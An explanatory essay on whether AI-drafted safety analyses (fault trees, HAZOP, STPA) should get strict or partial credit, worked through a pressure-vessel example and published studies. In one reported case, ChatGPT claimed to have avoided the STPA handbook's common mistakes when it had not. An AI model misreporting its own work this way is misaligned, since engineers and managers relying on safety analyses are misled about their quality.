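# Strict binary or graded scoring of AI outputs in safety-critical engineering

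## What is scored, and what strict and graded scoring mean

Safety-critical engineering deals with systems whose failure can kill people or do serious damage, such as aircraft brakes, chemical reactors and nuclear plants. Before such a system goes into service, engineers write down how it could fail and why they believe it is safe. Managers, regulators and independent assessors rely on those documents. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now also draft these documents. Somebody has to judge the drafts, both to correct them and to decide which AI system to trust with which job.

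The judging usually produces a number, which depends a good deal on how the scorer treats work that is partly right. For example, Diemert and Weber tested a language model on hazard analysis, and two other papers describe their result differently. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, reports that 64% of responses contained useful information. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that less than half of the outputs were correct. Both can be true because an answer can be useful without being correct, and the scorer has to decide whether to give such an answer any credit.

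### The artefacts

An artefact is the engineering document or design that somebody scores. Five types matter most here.

A fault tree starts from one bad outcome, the top event, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that would cause it. Logic gates join the events. An AND gate's output occurs only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate's output occurs if at least one does. NASA's manual for the method, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), points out that a tree covers a single top event and only the faults the analyst considers realistic.

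In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists how each part can fail and works out what each failure would do to the rest of the system. According to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the aim is to show which failures need treatment.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team from several disciplines goes through a design part by part. According to IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the team uses guide words such as "no" and "more" to think of ways the system could depart from what its designers intended.

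Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats a system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, and looks for commands that would be unsafe in some context. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) say it should catch accidents in which no component fails. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software mistook sensor noise from the unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

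A safety case is the argument built on the analyses. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that an STPA of a system with only 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, which describe how those unsafe actions could come about. A single overall impression of a document that long gives little indication of where it is wrong.

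### Criteria, rubrics and raters

Evaluators break the judgement of an artefact into criteria, each of which is one stated requirement. A rubric consists of all the criteria for a task and the rules for scoring and combining them. The rater is the person or AI model that applies the rubric. A language model in this role is called an AI judge.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sets four requirements for a rubric's criteria. They should be explicit, have stated relations to one another, be separable into independent units, and allow someone else to check them and reach the same result. The survey also classifies rubrics by how finely they divide the assessment. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions of quality separately. An atomic rubric reduces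 each criterion to a minimal yes-or-no proposition, so the rater decides whether it is met rather than to what degree.

That last contrast is the one between strict and graded scoring:

- **Strict binary scoring** gives a criterion 1 if the artefact fully meets it and 0 otherwise. Partial success earns nothing.
- **Graded scoring** allows a criterion three or more values, for example 0, 0.5 and 1, or a scale from 1 to 5.

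People often use strict scoring without calling it that. In the STPA tool that Raeisdanaei and colleagues built, a language model proposes unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and an engineer dismisses the incorrect ones. The engineer can only keep or dismiss each item, not mark it as partly right.

Safety engineering has precedents for both strict and graded scoring. Stamatelatos and colleagues defend the yes-or-no outcomes in fault trees on the ground that people agree more easily about failure than about success. It is debatable whether a new aircraft that flies slower than planned is a success, but there is little to debate about a crash. They also admit that partial failures, such as a valve that opens halfway, are awkward to model this way. To rate how much a fault matters, their handbook uses a four-step scale from negligible to catastrophic.

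A real draft illustrates the choice between strict and graded scoring. *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024) describes asking Microsoft Copilot for the fault tree of a system with three redundant components, A, B and C, of which two must work. The system fails when any two components fail, so the tree needs three pairs: A with B, A with C, and B with C. Copilot produced a plausible tree with only the first two pairs.

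Suppose the rubric has one criterion, "the tree contains every combination of failures that brings the system down". Under strict binary scoring, the draft gets 0. Graded scoring might give it 0.5. If the evaluator instead writes three criteria, one for each pair, and scores each strictly, the draft gets 1, 1 and 0. It then earns two thirds of the marks, even though every judgement was strict.

### Strict about a criterion, strict about an artefact

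Strictness can therefore apply at two levels, and a claim that somebody "scored strictly" is ambiguous until they say which. Write $x_i$ for the score on criterion $i$, with $x_i = 1$ if the artefact meets it and $x_i = 0$ if not, and let the rubric have $n$ criteria. The usual count is

$$S = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n .$$

The count is strict about each criterion but lenient about the artefact as a whole, because a draft that misses one requirement still gets credit for the others. Partial credit, meaning points for work that is partly right, can therefore come from grades within a criterion or from adding up scores across criteria.

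To be strict about the artefact as well, an evaluator needs a different rule. The simplest is the all-met pass,

$$P = x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_n ,$$

which equals 1 only if every criterion scores 1. A single miss makes it 0.

The two settings are independent. An evaluator can grade every criterion and still release the document only if it meets a strict pass/fail standard. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an AI tool for STPA that works roughly this way. The tool attaches a confidence field to each item of the analysis and always gives engineers the working files. It produces the PDF and email versions, meant for wider circulation, only if the analysis passes its validator cleanly or someone overrides the block on the record.

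Strict scoring of a whole output ignores how serious each fault is, a drawback reliability engineers know from their own calculations. The crudest estimate in the NASA handbook, the parts count, assumes that any component failure brings down the entire system. For two redundant amplifiers that each fail with probability $10^{-3}$, it puts the chance of system failure at $2 \times 10^{-3}$. The handbook then counts only the failure modes that could bring down the system on their own, including any doubtful ones, and the estimate drops to $2 \times 10^{-4}$, a tenth of the first figure. An all-met pass resembles the parts count. It won't overstate a draft's quality, but it fails a draft for a missing unit just as it does for a missing hazard.

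### A pressure vessel and two drafts

A small invented system illustrates these choices. It is a pressure tank that can rupture, which is a standard teaching case for fault trees. The NASA handbook works through an example at length, and the version here is simpler and uses round numbers.

A vessel holds gas under pressure. A relief valve vents the gas if the pressure climbs too high. Separately, an automatic trip cuts off the supply: a sensor reads the pressure, a controller decides, and a shutoff valve closes. The vessel ruptures if overpressure occurs AND the relief valve fails AND the trip fails. The trip needs all three of its parts, so it fails if the sensor OR the controller OR the shutoff valve fails. Overpressure occurs 0.1 times a year, and each component fails with probability 0.01 when the system calls on it. If the failures are independent, the trip fails with probability $1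 - 0.99^3 \approx 0.0297$, and the rupture frequency is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.0297 \approx 3 \times 10^{-5} \text{ per year},$$

or about once in 34,000 years.

An evaluator asks two AI systems for the fault tree and scores the results on ten criteria, each strictly.

| No. | Criterion | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States the top event | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Includes the overpressure cause | 1 | 1 |
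| 3 | Includes relief valve failure | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Includes sensor failure | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Includes controller failure | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Includes shutoff valve failure | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Upper logic gate is AND | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | Trip logic gate is OR | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | Gives failure data with units | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | States the independence assumption | 1 | 0 |
| | **Strict count** | **9** | **8** |

Draft A includes every event but uses an AND gate for the trip where it should use an OR gate, which makes the trip look far more dependable than it is. Draft B leaves out the controller and includes a note about the omission. It also multiplies the probabilities without stating that this assumes independent failures. Under strict scoring, Draft A meets 9 of the 10 criteria and Draft B meets 8, so neither would pass if all criteria had to be met.

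The criteria are ordinary. Rausand (2005), in lecture slides on fault tree construction, tells the analyst to define the top event by stating what happens, where and when, then to look for its immediate, necessary and sufficient causes and join them with AND or OR gates. The analyst should stop at independent events that have failure data. Criterion 9 mentions units because the example mixes a frequency (0.1 per year) with plain probabilities, and a reader who confuses the two will misread the result.

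The errors are ordinary too. Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024), in *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 four short system descriptions and ran each one 15 to 20 times. One system supplied air to an aircraft cabin through two air-conditioning packs. Both had to work, so losing either one was a failure, which calls for an OR gate in the fault tree. The model kept drawing an AND gate, even though its written analysis correctly explained that the system needed both packs. The researchers suspect that the word "BOTH" in the description caused this error. For another system, with two gas sensors, the model drew OR where AND was correct. Its fault trees for an aircraft's wheel brakes never included the emergency brake as a further layer of backup.

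GPT-4 is now several generations old. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) tested later models, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, on using a fault tree to track down malfunctions. Most of their errors were in planning the next step. In a small number of cases they misread the tree, including occasional mistakes about logic gates. This is only weak evidence that Draft A's mistake has become rare, because following a fault tree is a different task from drawing one.

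Siddique would object to this scoring, because he argues that five experienced engineers who analyse one system will build five different fault trees, and that their disagreement is legitimate. If so, a rubric based on one particular tree looks arbitrary. For the pressure vessel, scoring the logic and ignoring the layout answers the objection fairly well. An engineer could draw the same system as one OR gate over three AND gates, each joining overpressure, the relief valve and one part of the trip. That tree describes exactly the same ways to rupture, but a rater who applied criteria 7 and 8 to the layout would wrongly mark it down twice.

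His point about completeness is harder to answer, because nobody can verify before a system enters service that an analysis has found every route to harm. Leveson and Thomas illustrate a chain of events with a tank that bursts at its operating pressure because moisture has corroded the metal. None of the ten criteria covers corrosion, because the invented vessel does not corrode. Real vessels do, so a 10 out of 10 on a real rubric would mean only that the draft contains what the rubric's writer thought of.

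The strict count puts Draft A ahead by a point, but it does not show which draft an engineer could more safely work from. Clegg, Habli and McDermid faced the same comparison in their own results. They write that one might argue that AND in place of OR is a more serious error than a missing basic event, but that a missing event could be critical too, and much depends on where in the tree the fault is. A year later, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) returned to the question in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* and gave no general ranking, because two errors of the same type can differ in severity depending on their context.

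## How a partly correct safety analysis misleads its user

Draft A meets nine of the ten criteria but understates the frequency of rupture by a factor of about 30,000, because it uses an AND gate where an OR gate is correct. With the OR gate, the trip fails if any of its three parts fails, which has probability 0.0297. With the AND gate, the trip fails only if all three parts fail, which has probability $0.01^3 = 0.000001$. The rest of the calculation is right, but this error lowers the calculated rupture frequency from about 3 in 100,000 years to 1 in a billion years.

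Draft B leaves the controller out of its calculation, so it gives the trip a failure probability of $1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199$, or about 2 ruptures in 100,000 years. That figure is a third too low, and a reader who follows up the note about the missing controller will find out why.

| | Correct tree | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the trip fails | 0.0297 | 0.000001 | 0.0199 |
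| Ruptures per year | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-9}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Ruptures per year without the relief valve | $3 \times 10^{-3}$ | $10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-3}$ |

The last row concerns a decision someone might base on these figures. Suppose a manager is considering removing the relief valve to save the cost of maintaining it. According to Draft A's tree, the vessel would rupture once in ten million years without the valve, so the valve seems unnecessary. In fact, the vessel would rupture about once in 340 years. Draft B's tree gives once in 500 years, and the manager would presumably keep the valve.

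The wrong gate is a false statement in a document that otherwise reads well. A mostly correct draft can also mislead by omitting something without any indication, by surrounding an error with correct material that makes it believable, or by steering the reviewer's attention before the reviewer has thought about the system. The evidence for these effects varies widely in quality.

### False statements that read well

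An analysis can match an expert's wording closely and still be wrong in substance. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same prompt and the same piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows a plant's pipes, valves and instruments. The models produced worksheets dozens of pages long, which the researchers compared with one that experts had prepared.

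All four models scored above 86% on F1, a measure that combines how much of the output matches the reference with how much of the reference the output covers. Yet only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were semantically valid, meaning that their content made sense and not just their wording. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at 37%, only about 13 of them would be valid, and an engineer would have to work out which. The safeguards were also unbalanced, since the models mostly proposed procedures.

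The study used one diagram and one reference worksheet, so the percentages may not hold for other plants. The gap between the two measures is harder to dismiss, because both describe the same worksheets. An evaluator who had only the similarity score would have thought the models nearly as good as the experts.

In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in systems engineering documents and examined the errors behind it. Their benchmark was a US Defense Acquisition University teaching case about Bulldog, a fictional unmanned vehicle that finds and neutralises landmines. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude for 52 short passages like those in the case. They compared the results with the originals using MAUVE, an algorithm that measures how closely the distribution of machine text matches that of human text, where a score of 1 means the distributions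 are identical.

Every model scored below 0.001 with the first two versions of the prompts and between 0.91 and 0.99 with the third. The main change in the third version was a limit on the length of each answer, which is unlikely to have improved the engineering by that much.

The researchers then had two people independently code how the highest-scoring set, Claude's, differed from the experts' text. Three faults recurred: requirements fixed too early, numbers without basis, and demands nobody had asked for. For example, the experts put the cost of one vehicle at \$0.60 million, and the model put it at \$383 million. When the researchers asked separately for the cost of owning the whole fleet, the model gave \$25 million, less than a tenth of its price for one vehicle. The experts' figure was \$3.5 billion. Both of the model's answers had the proper form, with a minimum target, a more ambitious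 target and the budget year of the dollars. Topcu and colleagues considered this form especially misleading because readers would expect it from an expert.

They also point out that newer models had replaced the ones they tested by the time the paper appeared. A current model would probably not price a small ground vehicle above a fighter jet. But the gate error in Draft A is harder to spot than a wildly wrong price, because it is one symbol in a neat diagram and the resulting figure of one in a billion looks right for a safe system.

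### Omissions without notice

People are poor at noticing what a fault tree lacks. *Fault trees*, a 1978 paper on how a tree's layout affects people's estimates of failure, found that people were "quite insensitive" to what had been left out. Adding detail to the tree changed their perceptions only a little. Splitting one branch into two made that branch seem more important. People seem to judge a problem largely by the branches they are shown.

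Draft B's note covers the missing controller but not the unstated assumption of independent failures. Suppose that in the real plant the relief valve and the pressure sensor connect to the vessel through one shared pipe, and that deposits block the pipe one time in a thousand. A blockage disables both protections at once. The rupture frequency becomes

$$0.1 \times (0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01 \times 0.0297) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-4} \text{ per year},$$

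more than six times Draft B's figure. The missing controller cost only a third. So the unstated assumption could easily do more harm than the gap in the note, and nothing in the draft would prompt a reader to ask about pipes.

Extra text can also hide an omission. In the Bulldog case, the experts required a mine detection probability above 95% to protect troops. The model's version covered soldiers, civilians, infrastructure and information, and threats from terrorism to disease, but it gave no detection probability. A rater who rewards breadth could easily prefer the model's version.

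*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes a further cause. A model given a narrow task can omit a safety-critical signal that it would otherwise have reported. The paper connects this to older research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. That research predicts that a clinician who trusts an AI won't independently find what it omits. This prediction comes from the earlier literature, not from a trial with clinicians, but it fits the 1978 fault tree findings, in which the same blindness occurred without AI.

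### Correct parts that make wrong ones believable

*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) provides some of the best and earliest evidence on mixed output. Diemert and Weber asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT 78 questions about three increasingly complex versions of a water heater. Each question was whether a particular control action, such as switching on the heater too early, could lead to a dangerous event. They then sorted the words of every response into correct and useful, correct but not useful, and incorrect.

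Of the 78 responses, 50 (64%) contained something useful and 46 (59%) contained something incorrect. The two conflicting summaries of the study are based on these results. The claim that less than half of the outputs were correct probably refers to the 41% of responses with no incorrect words. The counts of 50 and 46 add up to 96, so at least 18 responses contained both useful and incorrect material.

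In one case, ChatGPT was asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could push the outgoing water above 90 degrees. It correctly answered no, but explained that the inflow valve does not affect the temperature of the outgoing water. This is false, because incoming water cools the tank. An analyst who checks the answer will find it right, but if they also accept the explanation, they could badly misjudge a later question about too little inflow.

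The share of incorrect words in these partly correct analyses rose with the complexity of the system, from 11% for the simplest heater to 17% and then 36% for the most complex. Even the most complex heater was very simple by engineering standards. Models have improved greatly since then, so these percentages are not a sound basis for judging a current one.

In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) describes giving ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asking for the hazards of a communications satellite. In STPA a hazard is a state of the whole system, such as an unstable orbit, but ChatGPT listed component failures. When corrected, it listed more component failures and said they followed the handbook. It also listed the handbook's common mistakes accurately but wrongly claimed to have avoided them. Thomas worries that a reviewer will take the accurate list as proof of understanding.

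He needed 22 rounds of correction and about two hours to get two acceptable hazards, while people new to the method usually need one to three rounds. He thought most of the wrong results would look reasonable to someone untrained in STPA, and that a team's managers might believe the method had worked. One trial with simple prompts on a model that is now old can't give a failure rate, but it does show that a reviewer may need to know the right answer already to see that a fluent one is wrong.

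*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) similarly argues that software reviewers cannot match their attention to risk when a language model wrote the change. Reviewers gradually learn where a human colleague tends to slip and look harder there, but a model's competence varies from one part of a change to the next while its presentation stays equally confident. In the pressure vessel case, too, the nine correct items in Draft A do not help the reader find the tenth, and they may well discourage the reader from looking.

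### First drafts that narrow the search

The effects described so far concern what the draft contains or omits. Siddique's theory of the competence shadow concerns the reviewer, who might have found a hazard alone but misses it after reading the AI's draft.

Siddique proposes four mechanisms. The draft frames what counts as a relevant failure. Checking the draft's items takes up time that the reviewer would otherwise spend looking for new ones. Engineers doubt a hazard of their own if the AI did not list it. And managers who see a draft appear in minutes shorten the schedule. He measures quality as the share of safety issues found. If the AI alone finds a share $q_{AI}$, a person alone finds $q_h$, and the reviewer keeps a fraction $a$ of that ability after reading the draft, then

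$$Q = q_{AI} + (1 - q_{AI})\, a\, q_h .$$

He sets $q_{AI} = 0.65$ and $q_h = 0.85$ and gives the four mechanisms the values 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. Their product, $a$, is about 0.10. The result is $Q \approx 0.68$, well below the 0.85 the person would have reached without AI.

This result is calculated from four values that Siddique says are illustrative and that nobody has measured in safety engineering. The largest drop, from 0.89 to 0.72, comes from the assumption that reviewers keep only 30% of their effort for independent search. Siddique also gives 74% as the minimum share of issues that the AI must find alone if the arrangement is to do no harm, but his formula and values give about 84%.

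*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from almost the same arithmetic. It treats the AI as a second layer of defence, so a hazard goes undetected only if both the person and the AI miss it. If the person finds 80% of hazards and the AI finds 70%, both miss $0.2 \times 0.3 = 6\%$, and together they find 94%. These figures are projections too. Siddique's formula gives about 95% if $a = 1$.

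The disagreement is therefore about whether the reviewer keeps searching. With Siddique's figures for the person and the AI, a reviewer working alone finds 85% of the issues. The AI's draft does more harm than good if the reviewer finds fewer than 57% of the issues the AI missed, a drop of about a third. That seems possible for a tired reviewer with a deadline, and less likely for one who has already made a list of hazards.

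The closest measurement comes from software. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) studied 29 professional developers as they reviewed programs with or without an automatically generated review, and recorded more than 50 hours of their work. The developers accepted most of the issues the language model raised and concentrated on the places it flagged instead of searching elsewhere. The generated review did not save them time or make them more confident in their own reviews. This is good evidence that a first draft directs attention, though the study tested code review and not hazard analysis.

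Siddique also cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This loss was measured, but again in another profession. His theory is also limited for scoring because it counts only issues found or missed, so a false statement such as Draft A's gate does not enter the formula.

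### The case for zero credit

If a half-right safety claim can do this much damage, it may be worth less than no claim. Let $V$ be the value of the work that a draft saves, $L$ the loss if its error goes through, and $c$ the probability that somebody catches the error in time. The draft is then worth

$$V - (1 - c)L .$$

If an uncaught error would do 1,000 times as much harm as the draft does good, the draft is worth having only if checkers catch the error more than 99.9% of the time. Having no draft saves no work, but it also can't mislead anyone into removing a relief valve.

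This supports strict scoring of the claim itself. Draft A should get no marks for its trip branch, even though all three components are there and only the gate is wrong. The user reads the branch to learn how the trip fails, and for that purpose it is almost as wrong as it could be. Half a mark would credit the events twice, since criteria 4 to 6 already cover them, and would make the error look milder than it is.

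Topcu and colleagues add that engineers build on early documents, so a false number or a premature requirement can spread into later decisions. Correcting it then costs more.

### The case against it

Experts can make good use of drafts that would fail a strict test. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for STPA on an automatic emergency brake and on a system that manages electricity demand. They compared the unsafe control actions it identified with those in published analyses by human experts. When ChatGPT did the whole analysis from one short request, it found some new items but missed some of the published ones. When experts led it through the steps and examined each answer before asking the next question, it found all the published items and the most new ones.

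Checking accounted for only part of the improvement. When the experts led ChatGPT step by step without examining its answers, it also recovered every published item, though it found fewer new ones. The closely supervised version took the most time and skill. Still, a rater who gave the unaided draft zero for incompleteness would have missed that it could help a competent team.

Results from other early trials are consistent with this. Siddique reports that Charalampidou and colleagues (2024) found that about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 produced needed expert correction. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini work alone, and neither managed to reason about the system as a whole or follow up on its own earlier output. In Iyenghar's *Clever Hans in the Loop?* (2025), experts worked with ChatGPT, and its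 risk analyses of four machines, including a motorised gate and a printing press, agreed completely with the reference answers.

Iyenghar's result may partly reflect a Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. If an expert keeps giving feedback until the output is right, the final agreement shows that the expert could repair the draft, but it is much weaker evidence that the draft was good to begin with. The argument about zero credit, though, depends on whether the draft can be repaired.

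Diemert and Weber found ChatGPT's explanations more useful than a bare yes or no would have been, even when the explanations were incorrect, because reviewing them often led to new insights. For this reason, they suspected that their word counts understated the tool's value. But they were two experienced STPA users looking for mistakes, and the same false explanations would not help a reader who simply believed them.

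The other objection is that a zero doesn't show why a draft failed. Draft B gets 0 for the missing controller, which the reader knows from the note to add, while Draft A gets 0 for the gate, which the reader has no reason to doubt. A draft with no trip branch would also get 0 for the gate. An engineer can fix Draft B's gap in minutes but may never find Draft A's error. Recording why each criterion failed would keep this information, and a scoring rule can also penalize errors more than omissions.

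Zero credit might even encourage omissions. Qi and colleagues compared a prompt written for STPA with a general one. The STPA prompt raised the share of correct items by about six percentage points, but it also produced 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per control action. An evaluator who looks only at the share of correct items would choose the STPA prompt and miss real hazards. Checking the list against a set of required hazards would reveal the loss, at least for the hazards in that set.

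### Who uses the draft, and who checks it

Each side is right about a different user. An analyst who will redraw every gate anyway has a high $c$ and can use Draft A as a starting point that needs one correction. A manager who reads only the rupture frequency has a $c$ of practically zero, so Draft A is worse than nothing for the manager, and a score of nine out of ten describes it badly. Draft B would serve the analyst well and the manager tolerably, if its figure is roughly right and the plant has no shared pipe.

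But planned checks do not always happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. Correcting a fault tree takes far more effort than correcting a label. An evaluator who assumes that a careful expert will check the analysis should therefore find out whether that expert will have the time and authority to change it.

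People also pass safety analyses on to others. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, the developers ran an STPA on their own tool, and one of the hazards they identified was a report being emailed with validation errors unresolved. Draft B has the same weakness. Its note protects the reader only while it stays attached, and somebody who copies the rupture frequency into a slide will probably leave the note behind. Giving credit for an admitted gap therefore makes much less sense for a figure that will circulate alone than for a working file.

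Zero credit is the safer rule for a claim that somebody will rely on without checking, but it wastes information when the work is a draft going to a competent reviewer. It is unknown whether the score itself makes users more careful. None of the studies cited here varied the scoring rule and measured how much people then relied on the work. The code review experiment varied whether developers had an AI review, and the labelling experiment varied how much effort a correction took.

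Strict scoring could conceivably backfire. A user who learns that Draft A scored 9 out of 10 under a rule with no partial credit may trust it more than if a lenient rater had given it the same score. To test this directly, researchers could give engineers the same flawed fault tree with a strict score, a graded score or no score, and count how many in each group find the incorrect gate.

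## Writing criteria that can be answered yes or no

Strict scoring only works if raters can answer each criterion with a yes or a no. "The fault tree is complete" does not allow that, because "complete" can reasonably be read in different ways. A rater who looks for the components would pass Draft A, which includes them all, but one who looks for every way the vessel can rupture would fail it, because its AND gate leaves out the ruptures that need only one fault in the trip.

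### From "complete" to a checkable criterion

The evaluator first separates the claims in a criterion. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics with language models, calls a criterion atomic if it contains exactly one requirement that can fail independently. "Complete" contains at least four such requirements, which are criteria 4, 5, 6 and 8 of the pressure vessel rubric: the tree includes the sensor, the controller and the shutoff valve, and it connects them correctly. A rater can check whether a tree includes the parts that the brief describes, but not whether an analysis covers every route to harm.

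Each criterion should also describe something the rater can look for in the artefact, such as "the tree includes sensor failure as an event" rather than "the analyst understands the trip". Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, a system that writes rubrics automatically, want every criterion to make sense on its own, because their AI judge is given only the response and one criterion at a time. The criterion should therefore include the expected answer. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "mentions the capital city of Canada", which should name Ottawa.

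Connections are harder to judge than parts. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) compared language models with teaching assistants on 40 criteria for UML diagrams, which engineers use to plan software. The hardest category concerned how many instances of one item may link to another, and agreement on one criterion in that category fell to 65.6%. Criterion 8 will therefore probably need more careful wording than criteria 4 to 6.

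A criterion also needs a rule for which answers count as equivalent. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact text matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Looser matching rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. For a fault tree, a list of accepted names for each component would be safer than looser matching.

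How much freedom a rater should have depends on how good the rater is. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had AI judges score proofs from 0 to 7. They compared instructions to credit valid alternatives with instructions to follow the marking scheme literally. The strongest judge, OpenAI's o3, had an average error of 0.96 points with the flexible instructions and 1.10 with the literal ones. Two weaker judges did better with the literal instructions. Newer models may handle flexible instructions better, but an evaluator who doesn't know how good the rater is should spell out the valid alternatives.

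Some criteria do not apply to every task, so raters need a "not applicable" option. One of Rubricon's criteria said that if a response mentioned lidocaine's status as an essential medicine, it had to do so correctly. A response that never mentioned the status scored 0. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, avoid this problem by leaving such criteria out of the total:

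$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points earned on applicable criteria}}{\text{points available on applicable criteria}} .$$

Whether a criterion applies should depend on the task, not on the draft. If a rater marked the controller criterion "not applicable" because Draft B leaves out the controller, the omission would raise Draft B's score from 8 out of 10 (80%) to 8 out of 9 (89%).

Tkachenko and colleagues also give their rubric writer a useful test. It has to think of a plausible wrong answer that would pass the criterion and a plausible right answer that would fail it. Criterion 8, "Trip logic gate is OR", fails the test, because the equally correct tree with one OR gate over three AND gates has no separate gate for the trip. Here is a better version:

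As rewritten, criterion 8 requires the fault tree to show a rupture when overpressure occurs, the relief valve fails, and any one of the trip components in the tree fails. The grader checks this by failing those trip components one at a time and tracing each result to the top event. Any arrangement of logic gates with this result passes. The criterion applies unless the brief describes a vessel without an automatic trip. If the brief has a trip and the tree doesn't, the tree fails.

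Draft A still fails and Draft B still passes, but the alternative layout now passes too. With the words "it includes", Draft B doesn't lose a second point for the missing controller, which criterion 5 already covers.

Positive wording also matters, because a response can pass a negative criterion by saying nothing. For example, a draft with no trip would pass "Does not use an AND gate for the trip". Rubricon removes such criteria for this reason, with exceptions such as necessary safety prohibitions.

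### When one error breaks several criteria

The evaluator could also have split "complete" into one criterion for each route to rupture. The vessel has three routes, each combining overpressure and relief valve failure with the failure of one trip component, which is the sensor, the controller or the shutoff valve. These three criteria would replace criteria 4, 5, 6 and 8. Draft A would fail all three, because the wrong gate in its tree requires every trip component to fail. Draft B would fail only one, because it omits the controller route.

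| Scoring | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Components and connection separately | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Three routes to rupture | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Three routes, with the wrong gate counted once | 6 of 7 | 7 of 9 |

Every judgement in the table is strict, but the draft rated better changes twice. In the last row, the rater records one failure for the gate and leaves the other two routes out of the total.

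Real evaluations also sometimes penalize one mistake more than once. Andy's *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts* describes a test in which language models plan how to make a part on a lathe. A plan that leaves the far end of the part unsupported also fails several later checks. Ma and colleagues found that their AI judge sometimes scored proofs too low because it counted a single flaw twice. Rosset and colleagues recommend criteria that do not overlap, so that one early mistake isn't penalized repeatedly.

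But a rater can also give too much credit for work that follows an error. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that applies a valid theorem to a wrongly defined graph, where the theorem is meaningless. AI judges that added up credit item by item missed this. Draft A raises the same problem. Its figure of one rupture in a billion years follows correctly from its own tree, so a criterion for correct arithmetic would reward a dangerously wrong number.

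*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, has a workable rule for identifying inherited errors. An error in a later step counts as inherited only if the step uses the earlier wrong result, adds no obvious mistake of its own, and would probably be correct if somebody corrected the earlier result. Under this rule, the error in Draft A's rupture frequency is inherited.

Whether to excuse an inherited error depends on what the score is for. If the evaluator is measuring how well a model builds fault trees, it is fair to count the wrong gate only once, since one correction repairs everything. But if the evaluator is deciding whether anyone may use the rupture frequency, the frequency should fail because it is wrong. For a similar reason, Rosset and colleagues keep a score for how well the agent carried out the task and a separate yes-or-no result for whether the user got what they wanted.

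### Splitting and bundling

Tkachenko and colleagues advise rubric writers to split most criteria that contain "and". Their example is "Includes the Greek alphabet and states that it has 24 letters". A response that included the alphabet but not the number would get no credit, so they split the criterion in two.

A criterion may bundle two requirements if neither has any value without the other. For example, one criterion asks for both the longitude (139.75° E) and the latitude (35.69° N) of the Imperial Palace in Tokyo.

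In engineering, a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than no answer. Suppose a hoist can lift 2,000 pounds, and a draft gives the limit as "2,000". If the number and the unit are separate criteria, the draft gets half the marks, but a reader who assumes kilograms could load the hoist to 2.2 times its limit. Leaving the limit blank would have been safer, because the reader would have had to look it up. The number and the unit therefore belong in one criterion. Likewise, a single criterion should cover both "close off the relief valve for testing" and "only after venting the vessel", because the first instruction is dangerous without the second.

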